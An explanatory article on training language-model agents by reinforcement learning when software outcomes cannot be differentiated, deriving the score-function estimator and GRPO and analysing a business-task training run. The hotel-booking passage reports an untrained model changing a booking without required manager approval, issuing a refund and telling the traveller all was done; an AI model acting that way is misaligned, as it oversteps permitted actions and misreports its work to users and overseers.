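# Training agents on software tasks whose outcomes cannot be differentiated: how a score replaces the missing gradient

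## What does it mean that a software task has no gradient?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. When connected to other software, it can do office work such as querying a database, clicking through a web page or editing a file. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting agent as two parts, the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that passes the model's output to its tools and returns their results to the model.

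Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that companies build copies of websites and spreadsheet programs to train agents, and that tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer record were a major area of growth. In most of these tasks, the score depends on the state in which the agent leaves the software. That state is either right or wrong, and it has no derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The earlier stage of a language model's training does have such a derivative.

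### Training with a gradient

Training a model means changing its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what it computes. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one for each weight, each giving the rate at which the quantity would change if that weight changed slightly. If the quantity is an error, a training algorithm can use the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

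Language models first learn from existing text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and computes probabilities for the next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Any slight increase in the probability of the correct word slightly lowers the loss.

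The gradient of the loss is calculated with the chain rule. When a weight affects one layer of the network, that layer affects the next, and the last layer affects the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is the product of the slopes along the way, summed over all the routes if there are several. Backpropagation carries out these multiplications from the loss backwards, so it needs a slope at every link. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the output and next-word loss of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, are real-analytic functions of its weights, which implies that they have derivatives of every order. The theorem assumes smooth components, so it doesn't cover activation functions with kinks or weights rounded to a coarse grid.

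In next-word prediction, the text itself supplies the correct next word, so there is no random step between the weights and the loss. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that backpropagation alone is enough only when the loss is a deterministic and differentiable function of the parameters. A task in a browser meets neither condition.

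### A refund and its four checks

Suppose a customer-service agent must refund $40 on order 1042 through an API (an interface that accepts structured requests from other programs), mark the customer's support ticket as solved in a browser, log the refund in a spreadsheet, and change nothing else.

The environment consists of the payment system, the ticket site, the spreadsheet and the records in them. An action is anything the agent does there, such as sending an API request, clicking a button or filling in a cell. After each action the agent receives an observation, such as a confirmation, an error message or a new page, but it never sees the whole state of the environment. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the hidden state includes the entire file system and all running processes, and the agent has only the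 history of its own actions and observations. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the next action given that history. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the freshly reset environment to the moment the agent stops. The end state is the contents of the databases, files and pages at that moment.

A program called a verifier then inspects the end state. For the refund it runs four checks, each of which is true or false:

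1. Order 1042 has exactly one new refund, and its amount is $40.00.
2. The customer's ticket has the status "solved".
3. The spreadsheet has one new row with the order number and the amount.
4. Nothing else differs from the starting state.

The last check guards against changes that the task did not ask for. Each check equals 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The reward, the number that the training algorithm receives for the rollout, is the product *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄, so a single failure makes it 0.

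Researchers use this rule in practice. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks in a sandbox called ThinkingBox, where the reward is the product of all the checks and stays at zero until the rollout ends. In one of their retail patterns, which is close to the example above, the agent must change or refund part of an order without modifying any unrelated customer or item. The verifier in *Anchor* (2026) grades only the final state of Odoo, a business-management program, so the same checks work for agents that write code and agents that click through a browser. An agent graded this way gets the same reward for the same end state, whether it closes the ticket before or after issuing the refund, and even if it opens three wrong pages on the way.

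### Three breaks in the chain

Backpropagating from that reward to the weights with the chain rule would require a slope for each of three links: from the weights to the actions, from the actions to the end state, and from the end state to the reward. None of these links has a usable slope.

The link from weights to actions stops being differentiable where the harness samples text from the model's probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, the words and word-pieces of its vocabulary. Suppose that where the amount belongs, the model gives probability 0.6 to "40", 0.3 to "400" and 0.1 to everything else. The harness draws a random number between 0 and 1, and emits "40" if the number is below 0.6 and "400" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the draw is 0.35, a small adjustment to the weights might raise 0.6 to 0.601, but the output would still be "40". The probabilities change smoothly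 with the weights, but for a fixed draw the token stays the same until a boundary between tokens passes the draw, when it changes abruptly. Because no derivative of the reward passes through the tokens, *NeuroMAS* (2026), a method for training several connected language models together, optimises whole sampled sequences.

The software's response to the agent's actions also changes in jumps. A payment API finds order 1042 or order 1043, which belongs to somebody else, and there is no order in between. Even with numeric screen coordinates, moving a click by one pixel either changes nothing or makes it miss the button. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, faced this problem when they trained a model to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A database engine executed each query, and a program compared the result with the known answer. Gradients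 can't pass back through a database engine, so the two researchers used reinforcement learning, with the reward as the only feedback.

The check comes last. It is a step function, which means it is constant except where it jumps. The check on the amount is 0 for refunds of $10, $39 and $400, and its slope is also 0 at each of those values. An agent that refunded $39 would receive the same reward as one that refunded $400, and the slope would not show either agent whether to raise or lower the amount.

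Repairing any one of these links leaves the other two broken. Engineers could replace the check on the amount with a smooth penalty, the squared difference between the refund and $40. At $400 this penalty has a slope of 720 per dollar, a strong indication that the amount in the database should be lower. But a parser produced that amount from a randomly drawn string, so the gradient cannot pass back beyond the database. If engineers instead replaced the payment system with a smooth approximation, the randomly drawn token would still keep the gradient from reaching the weights, and an exact check would still be flat. If the harness skipped the draw and sent the payment API a blend of six parts "40" to three parts "400", the API would return an error because it cannot interpret a blend. Relaxations and learned simulators attempt such repairs, and they have to deal with every link between the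 weights and the reward.

### Why distance to the right answer is a poor substitute

Rewarding an agent for how close its result is to the correct one gives a finer score than right or wrong, but it can favor the more harmful error. In the refund example, an agent that requests $400 instead of $40 is off by one character, while an agent that sends no request misses every character. Measured by characters, the first agent is much closer, even though it gave away $360 of the company's money and the second left an open ticket that a colleague can settle in a minute.

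Measuring in dollars ranks the two errors correctly, at 360 and 40, but it misses other mistakes. A refund of exactly $40 on order 1043 has the right amount, but the order number is off by one, so the money goes to a stranger. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026), a paper on checking language models' answers, reports a similar problem in mathematical text. Swapping two digits, so that 18 became 81, introduced a logical error but left a character-similarity score at about 0.93 out of 1.

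Errors of this sort are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their main fault. On average, in 2.9 percent of failures the agent looked everything up but never made the required change, and in 10.3 percent it made a change but got it wrong, for example by updating the wrong record. Most of the rest were failures to recover from tool errors or unsuccessful lookups. A score that rewarded agents for resembling a successful attempt would tend to favour the second group over the first, even though its errors are more common and more harmful.

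The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attributed the problem to digital information itself. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he observed that most familiar devices are analogue, so pressing a pencil slightly harder makes a slightly thicker line. In a computer, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and he denied that any meaningful measure of distance could ensure that small changes have small effects. When someone challenged this claim, he defended it with a counting argument in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). For example, a 16-bit payment field can hold any whole number of cents from 0 to 65,535, and changing at most 16 bits turns any value into any other. If each change moved the amount by no more than one cent, no two amounts could differ by more than 16 cents, and the field would be nearly useless. Some bits must therefore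 be "heavy", meaning that changing one can move the amount by more than a cent. In the usual binary encoding, the heaviest bit of this field is worth $327.68.

One can define distance as the number of bits that differ, which makes small changes have small effects by definition, but this doesn't help because the distance no longer reflects differences in money. The argument doesn't rule out a hand-made measure that works for one particular task, but it does explain why software comes with no general-purpose distance that a training algorithm can use.

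### The contrast with a physics simulator

A simulated puck on frictionless ice behaves more like the pencil. If a force of 10 newtons pushes a 2 kg puck from rest for one second, the puck travels 2.5 metres. With 10.1 newtons it travels 2.525 metres, so the slope is 0.25 metres per newton. If the target is at 3 metres and the loss is the squared distance to it, the chain rule gives a loss slope of −0.25 per newton at 10 newtons, so one run is enough to find that a harder push would help.

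The same calculation extends to long simulations. A simulator computes each state from the one before, and *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains how the derivatives of the individual steps multiply into a derivative of the whole trajectory. A gradient obtained by differentiating through the environment and the reward is called a pathwise gradient. Animators and engineers use pathwise gradients to infer a material's stiffness from a video, or to design a robot's body and controller together.

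Physics is not smooth throughout, however, because objects collide, and friction makes them stick and slip. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a ball thrown towards a wall. A slightly different throw clears the wall instead of striking it, and the distance covered jumps. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) restates that the pathwise estimate is correct on average if the reward is continuous, but may not be if the reward is discontinuous. Shu and colleagues add that even an exact gradient can fail to speed up optimisation. The useful distinction is therefore between continuous and discontinuous maps, and a simulator full of collisions is partly discontinuous, like the refund. Unlike the ticket site, though, the simulator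 has long smooth stretches between the jumps.

### The outcome of one rollout and the chance of success

For a single rollout with its random draws fixed, the reward is 0 or 1, and a small change in the weights almost never alters it. Such a change can, however, alter the average reward over many rollouts.

Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a simple check that returns 1 when a number is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The number is a setting θ plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At θ = −1, the check passes about 16 percent of the time. The slope in any single trial is zero, so averaging the slopes of a million trials also gives zero. But the pass rate rises with θ, at about 0.24 per unit at that point, and this is the slope that training needs. Schulman and colleagues state the general rule that the derivative and the average can be exchanged only if the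 outcome is a continuous function of the parameters, and they give a step function as an example of where this fails.

An agent needs no added noise, because it already draws its tokens at random. Suppose everything else in the refund task has gone well and the policy must only choose between "40" and "400". Let *w* be the score the network assigns to the correct token minus the score it assigns to the other. The standard formula for converting scores to probabilities gives a chance of success of 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 0.500 at *w* = 0 and 0.525 at *w* = 0.1. Each rollout still receives a reward of 0 or 1, but a small increase in *w* slightly raises the chance of a 1.

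For the whole task, write τ for a rollout, *R*(τ) for its reward and *p*(τ; θ) for its probability when the weights are θ. The expected reward is

*J*(θ) = Σ *p*(τ; θ) *R*(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. With a pass/fail reward *J*(θ) is simply the probability of success. The weights appear in only one place on the right-hand side. *R*(τ) is a fixed 0 or 1 for each rollout, however abruptly it differs from one rollout to the next. *p*(τ; θ) is a product of the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote, multiplied by the probabilities of the environment's replies, which do not depend on the weights. Each token probability is a smooth function of the weights, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues and with the exceptions they note. Products of smooth functions are smooth, and so are sums of finitely many of them. A limit on the length of a rollout keeps the number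 of terms finite, though astronomically large. To differentiate *J*(θ), nobody has to differentiate the payment system or the check.

Random sampling thus breaks the chain of derivatives from the weights to the outcome of a particular rollout, but it also makes the probability of success a smooth function of the weights. An agent that always emitted its most probable token would lose this smoothness. In a deterministic environment, for example, it would succeed every time or never, so its success rate would be a step function of the weights.

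Li and colleagues measured both quantities by running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. It succeeded at least once on 89.35 percent of the tasks and all 20 times on only 10.93 percent, so on roughly 78 percent of them the same weights produced both a success and a failure. Its average success rate was 51.70 percent. They then trained the model with the verdicts of 0 and 1 as its reward, using a method from the score-function estimator family, which estimates the gradient of *J*(θ) from sampled actions and their rewards. Training raised the average to 60.78 percent without differentiating the software.

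## How can a model be trained when the software cannot be differentiated?

The probability of success, *J*(θ), has a gradient, but nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require summing over everything the agent could write and every reply the software could give. Developers estimate it from a sample of rollouts. For each rollout, they need the reward and the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, which it already computes when generating them.

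### Deriving the score-function estimator

The derivation starts by differentiating the sum one rollout at a time. *R*(τ) is a fixed number for each rollout, so only the probability changes with the weights:

∇*J*(θ) = Σ ∇*p*(τ; θ) *R*(τ).

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the weights. The equation is exact, but sampling can't estimate the sum in this form. Sampling works when each term is multiplied by the probability of its rollout, because each rollout then turns up in proportion to how much it should count. Here each term is multiplied by the slope of that probability instead, and no harness can draw rollouts in proportion to a slope.

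A rule from calculus supplies the missing factor. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity, so ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, and therefore ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*. Substituting this gives

∇*J*(θ) = Σ *p*(τ; θ) *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ; θ).

The right-hand side is the average of *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ; θ) over the rollouts that the current model produces. A developer can estimate it by running the agent *N* times, computing this product for each rollout and taking the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any *N*, but noisy when *N* is small. Statisticians call ∇log *p* the score function, which is unrelated to the score that a verifier returns.

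The formula still seems to require the probability of the whole rollout, including the software's replies. Write π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; θ) for the probability that the policy takes action *a*ₜ after history *h*ₜ, and *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for the probability that the environment replies with observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The probability of the rollout is the product of all these terms. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

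log *p*(τ; θ) = Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; θ) + Σ log *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The second sum doesn't contain θ, so its slope is zero and it drops out:

∇log *p*(τ; θ) = Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; θ).

Suppose the payment API times out on 2 percent of calls. The timeouts affect which rollouts are sampled, but the developer doesn't need to know the rate because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) factors the probability of a rollout in the same way. The problems it aims to solve include those where the function is a black box and an observer sees only its output.

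Researchers in several fields found this estimator independently. Ronald Williams called it REINFORCE in 1992, and other writers call it the likelihood-ratio method. Schulman and colleagues state that it is valid when the probability is a continuous function of the parameters, even if the quantity being averaged jumps from one outcome to the next, as a pass/fail reward does.

The estimator also requires that the set of possible outcomes stay the same when the parameters change. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly from the range between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator returns −1/2 because changing θ changes which numbers can occur. A language model avoids this problem because the formula that converts its outputs to probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A change in the weights therefore makes rollouts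 more or less likely without adding or removing any. The problem can return if the harness discards improbable tokens before each draw.

Schulman and colleagues also show how to compute the estimate with ordinary backpropagation. They draw a calculation as a graph whose nodes are either deterministic functions or random draws. In the refund task, the random draw of a token blocks the path from the weights to the check, so the links beyond it need not be differentiable, and nobody even has to know their formula. The developer builds a substitute objective,

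*L*(θ) = *R*(τ) × Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; θ),

treats the reward as a constant, and backpropagates from *L* to the weights. Apart from the sign and the factor *R*(τ), this is the next-word loss from the earlier stage of training, applied to text that the model wrote itself. Backpropagation passes through the neural network as usual and stops at the token probabilities. The result in the database enters only as the multiplier.

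### A choice between two tokens

The choice between "40" and "400" is simple enough to check by hand. As before, *w* (called a logit) is the network's output for "40" minus its output for "400", and the probability of success is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)). Differentiating *p* directly with respect to *w* gives *p*(1 − *p*).

The estimator gives the same answer from rewards alone. If the agent draws "40", the reward is 1 and the slope of log *p* is 1 − *p*, so the rollout contributes 1 − *p*. If it draws "400", the reward is 0 and the rollout contributes nothing. The agent draws "40" with probability *p*, so the average contribution is *p*(1 − *p*).

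At *w* = 0 the slope is 0.25, which matches the earlier figures, where raising *w* by 0.1 lifted the chance of success from 0.500 to 0.525. The slope shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1, and is 0.0099 at both *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99. An agent that almost never succeeds therefore gets a very weak push towards success, even though it has the most to learn.

### Subtracting a baseline

In the two-token example, only successes change the weights, because a failed rollout has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing to the update. If the verifier had given a reward of 1 for failure and 2 for success, every rollout, including the failures, would have raised the probability of its own tokens. The average of the gradient estimates over many rollouts would still point in the right direction, but individual estimates would vary much more.

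Subtracting a constant *b*, called a baseline, from every reward reduces the noise and leaves the average unchanged. The extra term is *b* multiplied by the average of ∇log *p*, and that average is zero:

Σ *p* ∇log *p* = Σ ∇*p* = ∇ Σ *p* = ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Schulman and colleagues recommend the average reward as a baseline because it generally reduces the variance substantially.

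In the two-token case at *p* = 0.5, a rollout without a baseline contributes either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a success contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A failure has an advantage of −0.5, and the slope of the log-probability of "400" is also −0.5, so it contributes 0.25 too. Every rollout therefore gives the exact slope. The improvement is smaller at other values of *p*. At *p* = 0.2, for example, a baseline of 0.2 reduces the standard deviation of a single estimate from 0.32 to 0.24. With a baseline, failures also contribute to the estimate, because lowering the probability of "400" raises the probability of "40".

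### GRPO and a group of eight rollouts

The average reward differs from task to task, so a developer has to estimate it. Older methods often trained a second neural network to do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 while training a model for mathematics. GRPO runs the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

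Suppose the agent attempts the refund task eight times from the same starting state, and two attempts pass all four checks. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its deviation divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for each pass and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

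The division gives more weight to whichever outcome is rare in the group. If only one of the eight had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven passes, the single failure would have received −2.65. The division also changes what the training optimises, because GRPO still follows the gradient of each task's success rate but no longer weights the tasks equally. In the two-token task, with large groups, the slope *p*(1 − *p*) is replaced by its square root, so a task at *p* = 0.1 counts 60 percent as much as a task at *p* = 0.5, instead of 36 percent.

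Another, smaller departure from the derivation is that the group average includes the reward of the rollout it is compared with, while a baseline should not depend on that rollout. Before the division, this shrinks the expected update by one-eighth in a group of eight but does not change its direction.

If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Such a zero-signal group takes as much compute to run as any other but contributes no gradient from the rewards. Very hard and very easy tasks usually produce zero-signal groups.

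GRPO implementations normally use another form of the substitute objective, which Schulman and colleagues also describe. It replaces log π with the ratio of a token's probability under the current weights to its probability when the agent wrote it. Both forms have the same gradient until the first weight update after sampling. The ratio lets the trainer take several small steps on one batch of rollouts. Once a token's ratio moves past a set limit in the rewarded direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

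### Which tokens receive the advantage

Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a refund rollout that passes, +1.73 applies to the order number, the amount, the model's intermediate reasoning and the greeting to the customer. In one that fails, −0.58 applies to every token, including those that looked up the order correctly. Six refunds that fail for six different reasons each receive the same −0.58. Shi, Chen and colleagues observe in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* that most leading methods learn mainly from a single number that indicates whether an attempt worked but not why it failed.

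The record of a rollout also contains text that the agent didn't write, such as confirmations, error messages, web pages and the user's replies. A language model can compute probabilities for these tokens too, so a trainer that treated the record as one long text would apply the advantage to them and push the model to predict whatever the payment system returned during successful rollouts. In the derivation, however, these tokens belong to the environment's terms, *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ), whose slope is zero. Trainers therefore apply a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes the environment's tokens from the objective but leaves them in the history that the model reads. Microsoft Research's *ECHO Terminal Agents Learn World Models for Free* starts from the question of why reinforcement learning trains only on an agent's commands when every command produces a response in the terminal.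 The policy gradient doesn't use that response as a target, but other objectives might.

### Other methods that need only the score

GRPO is one of several ways to train on a reward that cannot be differentiated. A simpler one is filtered fine-tuning. The developer runs the agent many times, keeps the rollouts that passed, and trains the model to predict the agent's tokens in them, as if they were ordinary text. In the group of eight, the developer trains on the two rollouts that passed and discards the other six.

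Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its passed rollouts, and its first update matches the score-function estimator with a pass/fail reward and no baseline, apart from the size of the step. Since *R* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, summing ∇log *p* over the passed rollouts gives the same total as summing *R*(τ) ∇log *p* over all of them. The equivalence weakens if the developer keeps training on the same saved rollouts, because they no longer come from the current model. In either case, the verifier determines what the model imitates. If it wrongly passes a rollout that issues a $400 refund, that rollout joins the training set.

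Evolution strategies do not use backpropagation. The developer adds small random changes to the weights, runs the agent with each altered copy, and shifts the original weights towards the changes that earned higher rewards. The same derivation applies if the weights are sampled instead of the tokens. When the changes come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a copy with weights θ + σε contributes its reward multiplied by ε/σ to the gradient estimate.

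For the two-token task, a developer could estimate the slope at *w* = 0 by comparing the success rates at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, which are 73.1 and 26.9 percent. Half the difference is 0.231, close to the true slope of 0.25. This is easy for one weight, but a large model has billions, and Schulman and colleagues warn that the variance of score-function estimates tends to grow with the number of sampled quantities.

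None of the three methods needs a derivative of the software, and the result in the database reaches the training algorithm only through the score. Changing only a rollout's score changes the update, while a different end state with the same score leaves the multiplier on that rollout unchanged. Training on demonstrations written by people needs no score, but the agent doesn't learn from the outcomes of its own actions.

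### ThinkingBox as a training environment

In the ThinkingBox run, Microsoft researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.8-27B on business software. In each rollout, the agent talks with a user simulated by another language model and uses tools such as a booking system or a ticket queue. Every rollout starts from the same records in a separate session. Li and colleagues explain that rollouts must not share database rows or side effects, because the rewards would otherwise be unreliable. In a group of eight, for example, a refund issued in one rollout could make the next one fail even if the agent made no mistake.

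When the conversation ends, the verifier compares the database with the expected end state. It scores most tasks 1 or 0 from this comparison alone, but for a few, a model judge also checks the final message. Because this score is the reward, training requires no sample solutions and no separately trained reward model.

A crash or timeout ends a rollout without showing whether the agent was doing well, so someone has to decide how to count it. Counting it as a failure in the earlier group of eight would assign −0.58 to tokens that may have been correct. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox, with a common interface for training environments, that reports infrastructure failures separately and never converts them into task failures. In two smaller training runs, Li and colleagues dropped groups cut short by timeouts, but they counted system errors as failures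 when they measured success on the benchmark.

### Choosing 187 tasks

The researchers chose training tasks from a larger pool, separate from the 507 benchmark tasks, and used the untrained model to find those of suitable difficulty. For each candidate task they ran the model *n* times, counted *k* successes, and described the unknown success rate with a Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is given the results. The added halves come from the Jeffreys prior and keep a few identical results from implying certainty, since a model that fails all of its trial runs might still succeed occasionally.

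They then divided the range of success rates into five bands and put each task in the band that held the largest share of its curve:

| Band | Success rate of the untrained model | Used to train Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | below 8% | no |
| Hard | 8% to 40% | yes |
| Medium | 40% to 60% | yes |
| Easy | 60% to 90% | yes |
| Too easy | 90% or more | no |

If a task has no successes in eight trial runs, for example, about 76 percent of the area under its curve lies below a success rate of 8 percent, so the task falls into the lowest band and is dropped. A task with two successes counts as hard and stays. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on the candidate tasks to check that they could be solved. The selection left 187 tasks.

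So the score was used twice in this run, first to choose the tasks the model would practise on and then to reward its attempts. The selection is hard for outsiders to examine. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that Microsoft published the training code but not the 187 tasks. The repository contained 39 example tasks for testing the interface. Installation also required a second repository, which was not accessible on 25 October 2026, so outsiders could not reproduce the run by following the published instructions.

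### Fifty training steps

Each training step scheduled 18 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 144 rollouts. When all eight rollouts for a task received the same reward, the trainer replaced that group with another, a technique that Li and colleagues took from DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement-learning system. The replacements kept each update full of groups with a usable signal but required extra rollouts.

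Fifty steps amount to 7,200 rollouts in 900 groups, so each of the 187 tasks supplied nearly five groups on average. The trainer updated all 27 billion weights, and 24 H100 processors alternated between running the agent and computing gradients. The trainer applied no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the advantage was the only training signal.

Li and colleagues then gave the trained model the same test as the untrained one, with 20 attempts at each benchmark task. The agent's tokens and the simulated user's phrasing varied between attempts.

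| Result on 507 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.70%) | 6,163 (60.78%) |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The average rose by 9.08 percentage points, which is about four times the standard error of the rise, even on a cautious calculation that treats the two tests as unrelated samples. Chance in the benchmark runs is therefore unlikely to explain it. GPT-5 Chat played the simulated user during training and GPT-5.4-mini did so in the benchmark, so the model had not simply adapted to one simulated user's habits.

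The researchers' choice of stopping step is a weaker point. They list step 50 as the best checkpoint of the run but don't name the tasks they used to choose it. If they compared checkpoints on the benchmark itself, the reported gain is slightly too high.

### The hotel booking

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a benchmark task in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager to approve this change first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model changed the room anyway, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20 attempts. According to PyTorchKR, all the expected records were correct in 19 of those attempts, compared with five before training.

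Those 15 failures ended with the database showing a new room and a refund that policy did not yet permit, even though every tool call could have been valid in form. Training made this kind of behaviour less likely on the 187 practice tasks, and the change carried over to a booking the model had not practised on.

How well the improvement generalizes is less clear. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's blog post presented the benchmark as an out-of-distribution test, with tasks from different domains than the training tasks. The code repository's README described it as transfer to unseen tasks in the same workflow domains and explicitly disclaimed the broader interpretation. Because the training tasks are unpublished, the README's narrower claim is safer. The results are good evidence that the model improved on new tasks similar to those it practiced on, but they don't show how it would do in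 an unfamiliar line of business.

### More consistent, but no broader

The number of tasks passed on all 20 attempts almost tripled while the average rose by less than a fifth. This is partly because a small improvement on tasks that the model usually solves can greatly increase the number it passes every time. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 attempts in a row, while one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance.

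The number of tasks passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. The researchers say the combination is consistent with "sharpening", in which training concentrates probability on approaches that already worked and some rarer successful ones disappear. PyTorchKR notes that they cite earlier work on reasoning models with the same pattern, where the trained models did better with a few attempts per problem and the original models did better with many. Such a result is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce a solution that turns up in a group, so it has nothing to reinforce when the model never finds one.

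The loss of seven tasks is too small to show that the model's range narrowed. A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time will fail it 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, so some tasks would drop out of the count in a repeat test with the same weights. The evidence that the model became more consistent is much stronger.

The trained Qwen model was also still much less reliable than the most reliable models. Its average was higher than GPT-6 Astra's, at 60.78 against 58.31 percent, but it passed only 107 tasks on every attempt, compared with 231 for GPT-6 Astra.

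### Uneven gains and a weaker small model

The gains varied by domain. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded far less often before training. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Domain | Qwen3.8-27B before | Qwen3.8-27B after | Qwen3.5-9B before | Qwen3.5-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03 | 67.91 | 19.90 | 41.89 |
| Car insurance | 47.85 | 56.45 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
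| Hotel booking | 53.41 | 62.69 | 4.71 | 15.38 |
| Bank IT support | 47.88 | 62.40 | 1.15 | 2.36 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.69 | 54.51 | 2.33 | 3.37 |
| All tasks | 51.70 | 60.78 | 5.65 | 13.33 |

The larger model gained 14.5 points in bank IT support but only 3.9 in retail. The standard error of each retail figure is about 4 points, so the retail gain on its own could easily be chance.

The smaller model more than doubled its average success rate but still failed about 87 percent of the time. Over half of its gain came from retail, the one domain where it had often succeeded before training. In bank support and consulting, where it had passed at most about one attempt in 50, it gained little more than a percentage point. One would expect this pattern from a method that learns by comparing successes with failures. Before training, the model had failed all 20 attempts on 359 of the 507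 benchmark tasks.

However, the two runs differed in more than model size, so they don't isolate its effect. The 9B model trained on 157 tasks, all from the hard and medium bands, and its trainer did not replace zero-signal groups. Its training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It also included a mild penalty for moving away from the original model, so part of the gradient did not come from the score.

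A third run is evidence against blaming LoRA or the missing replacements for the weak result. Li and colleagues trained the older Qwen3.6-27B with LoRA and without replacements, and its average rose from 32.94 to 53.17 percent. This gain of 20 points is more than double that of Qwen3.8-27B, but the older model ended only slightly above where the newer one started. None of the three runs has a counterpart trained on the same tasks with a different reward or by filtered fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from GRPO and how much any method using the same verdicts would have achieved.

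## What does training lose without a gradient through the software?

The score-function estimator uses the value of a rollout's reward but not its gradient, so its update makes whole rollouts more or less likely but contains no information about which change would have improved them. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, compares the pass/fail reward for generated code to a filter that accepts or rejects finished programs but doesn't teach the intermediate steps.

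If the whole refund task were differentiable and ended in the squared penalty, the slope would be −2 per dollar at $39 and 720 per dollar at $400, so an agent that requested $39 should refund slightly more and one that requested $400 should refund much less. The score-function estimator finds the right amount only if some other rollout happens to request $40.

### A noisier estimate

Learning by comparison also makes the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose a program draws a number from a bell curve with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the loss is the squared distance to 3. At θ = 0, the true slope of the average loss is −6. A pathwise estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of 2 around that value. A score-function estimate has a standard deviation of 14.9, or 9.1 if the average loss is subtracted as a baseline. Even with the baseline, the score-function estimate needs about 20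 times as many draws to match the precision of the pathwise estimate.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer et al., 2025) illustrates this difference with an experiment on a two-dimensional test function. The researchers moved four bell-shaped distributions across the function to find its highest values. One distribution used the score-function estimator. The other three used pathwise gradients, taken from the function itself, an accurate learned approximation of it, and an inaccurate one. All three pathwise versions varied much less from update to update than the score-function version. When the researchers reused one set of samples for several score-function steps, correcting with probability ratios as GRPO does, the updates became considerably noisier. Clipping the ratios prevented the worst instability but barely reduced the variance.

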